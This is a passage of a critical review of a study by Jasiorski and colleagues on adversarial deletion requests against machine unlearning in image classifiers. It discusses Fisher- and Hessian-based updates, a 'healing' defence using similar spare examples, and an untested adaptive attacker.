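With this update, choosing images by the model's outputs lowered accuracy by a further 78 percentage points. With an update based on Fisher information, another measure of how sensitive the model is to its parameters, accuracy was only about six points lower in the second test (78.2%) than in the first (84.4%). This suggests that how much seeing the outputs helps an attacker depends heavily on the unlearning method.

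Jasiorski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the model's parameters is much stronger than one who does not know the training data. This is plausible, but none of the reported tests used the parameters to choose which data to delete. The unlearning methods were also unstable even without an attacker. After random deletion of 5% of CIFAR-10, the Fisher update left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing. The Hessian-based update left it between 16% and 88%, depending on the settings.

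The evidence that similar spares work better than random ones is also mixed. On the images with the worst scores, similar spares did better in three of four comparisons, but the reported figure for similar spares is the best result from several similarity measures. In the hardest case, after five passes, random spares did better by about five points.

Healing may also work against the purpose of deletion. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that a similar replacement restores some properties of the deleted example to the model. This may be acceptable if the law only requires the owner to stop using a particular record, but less so if the person wants the model to lose what it learned from their data.

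They did not test healing against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew about the reserve could ask to delete examples that have no close match in it. The threshold would then prevent the owner from replacing them, and raising it would admit less similar spares.
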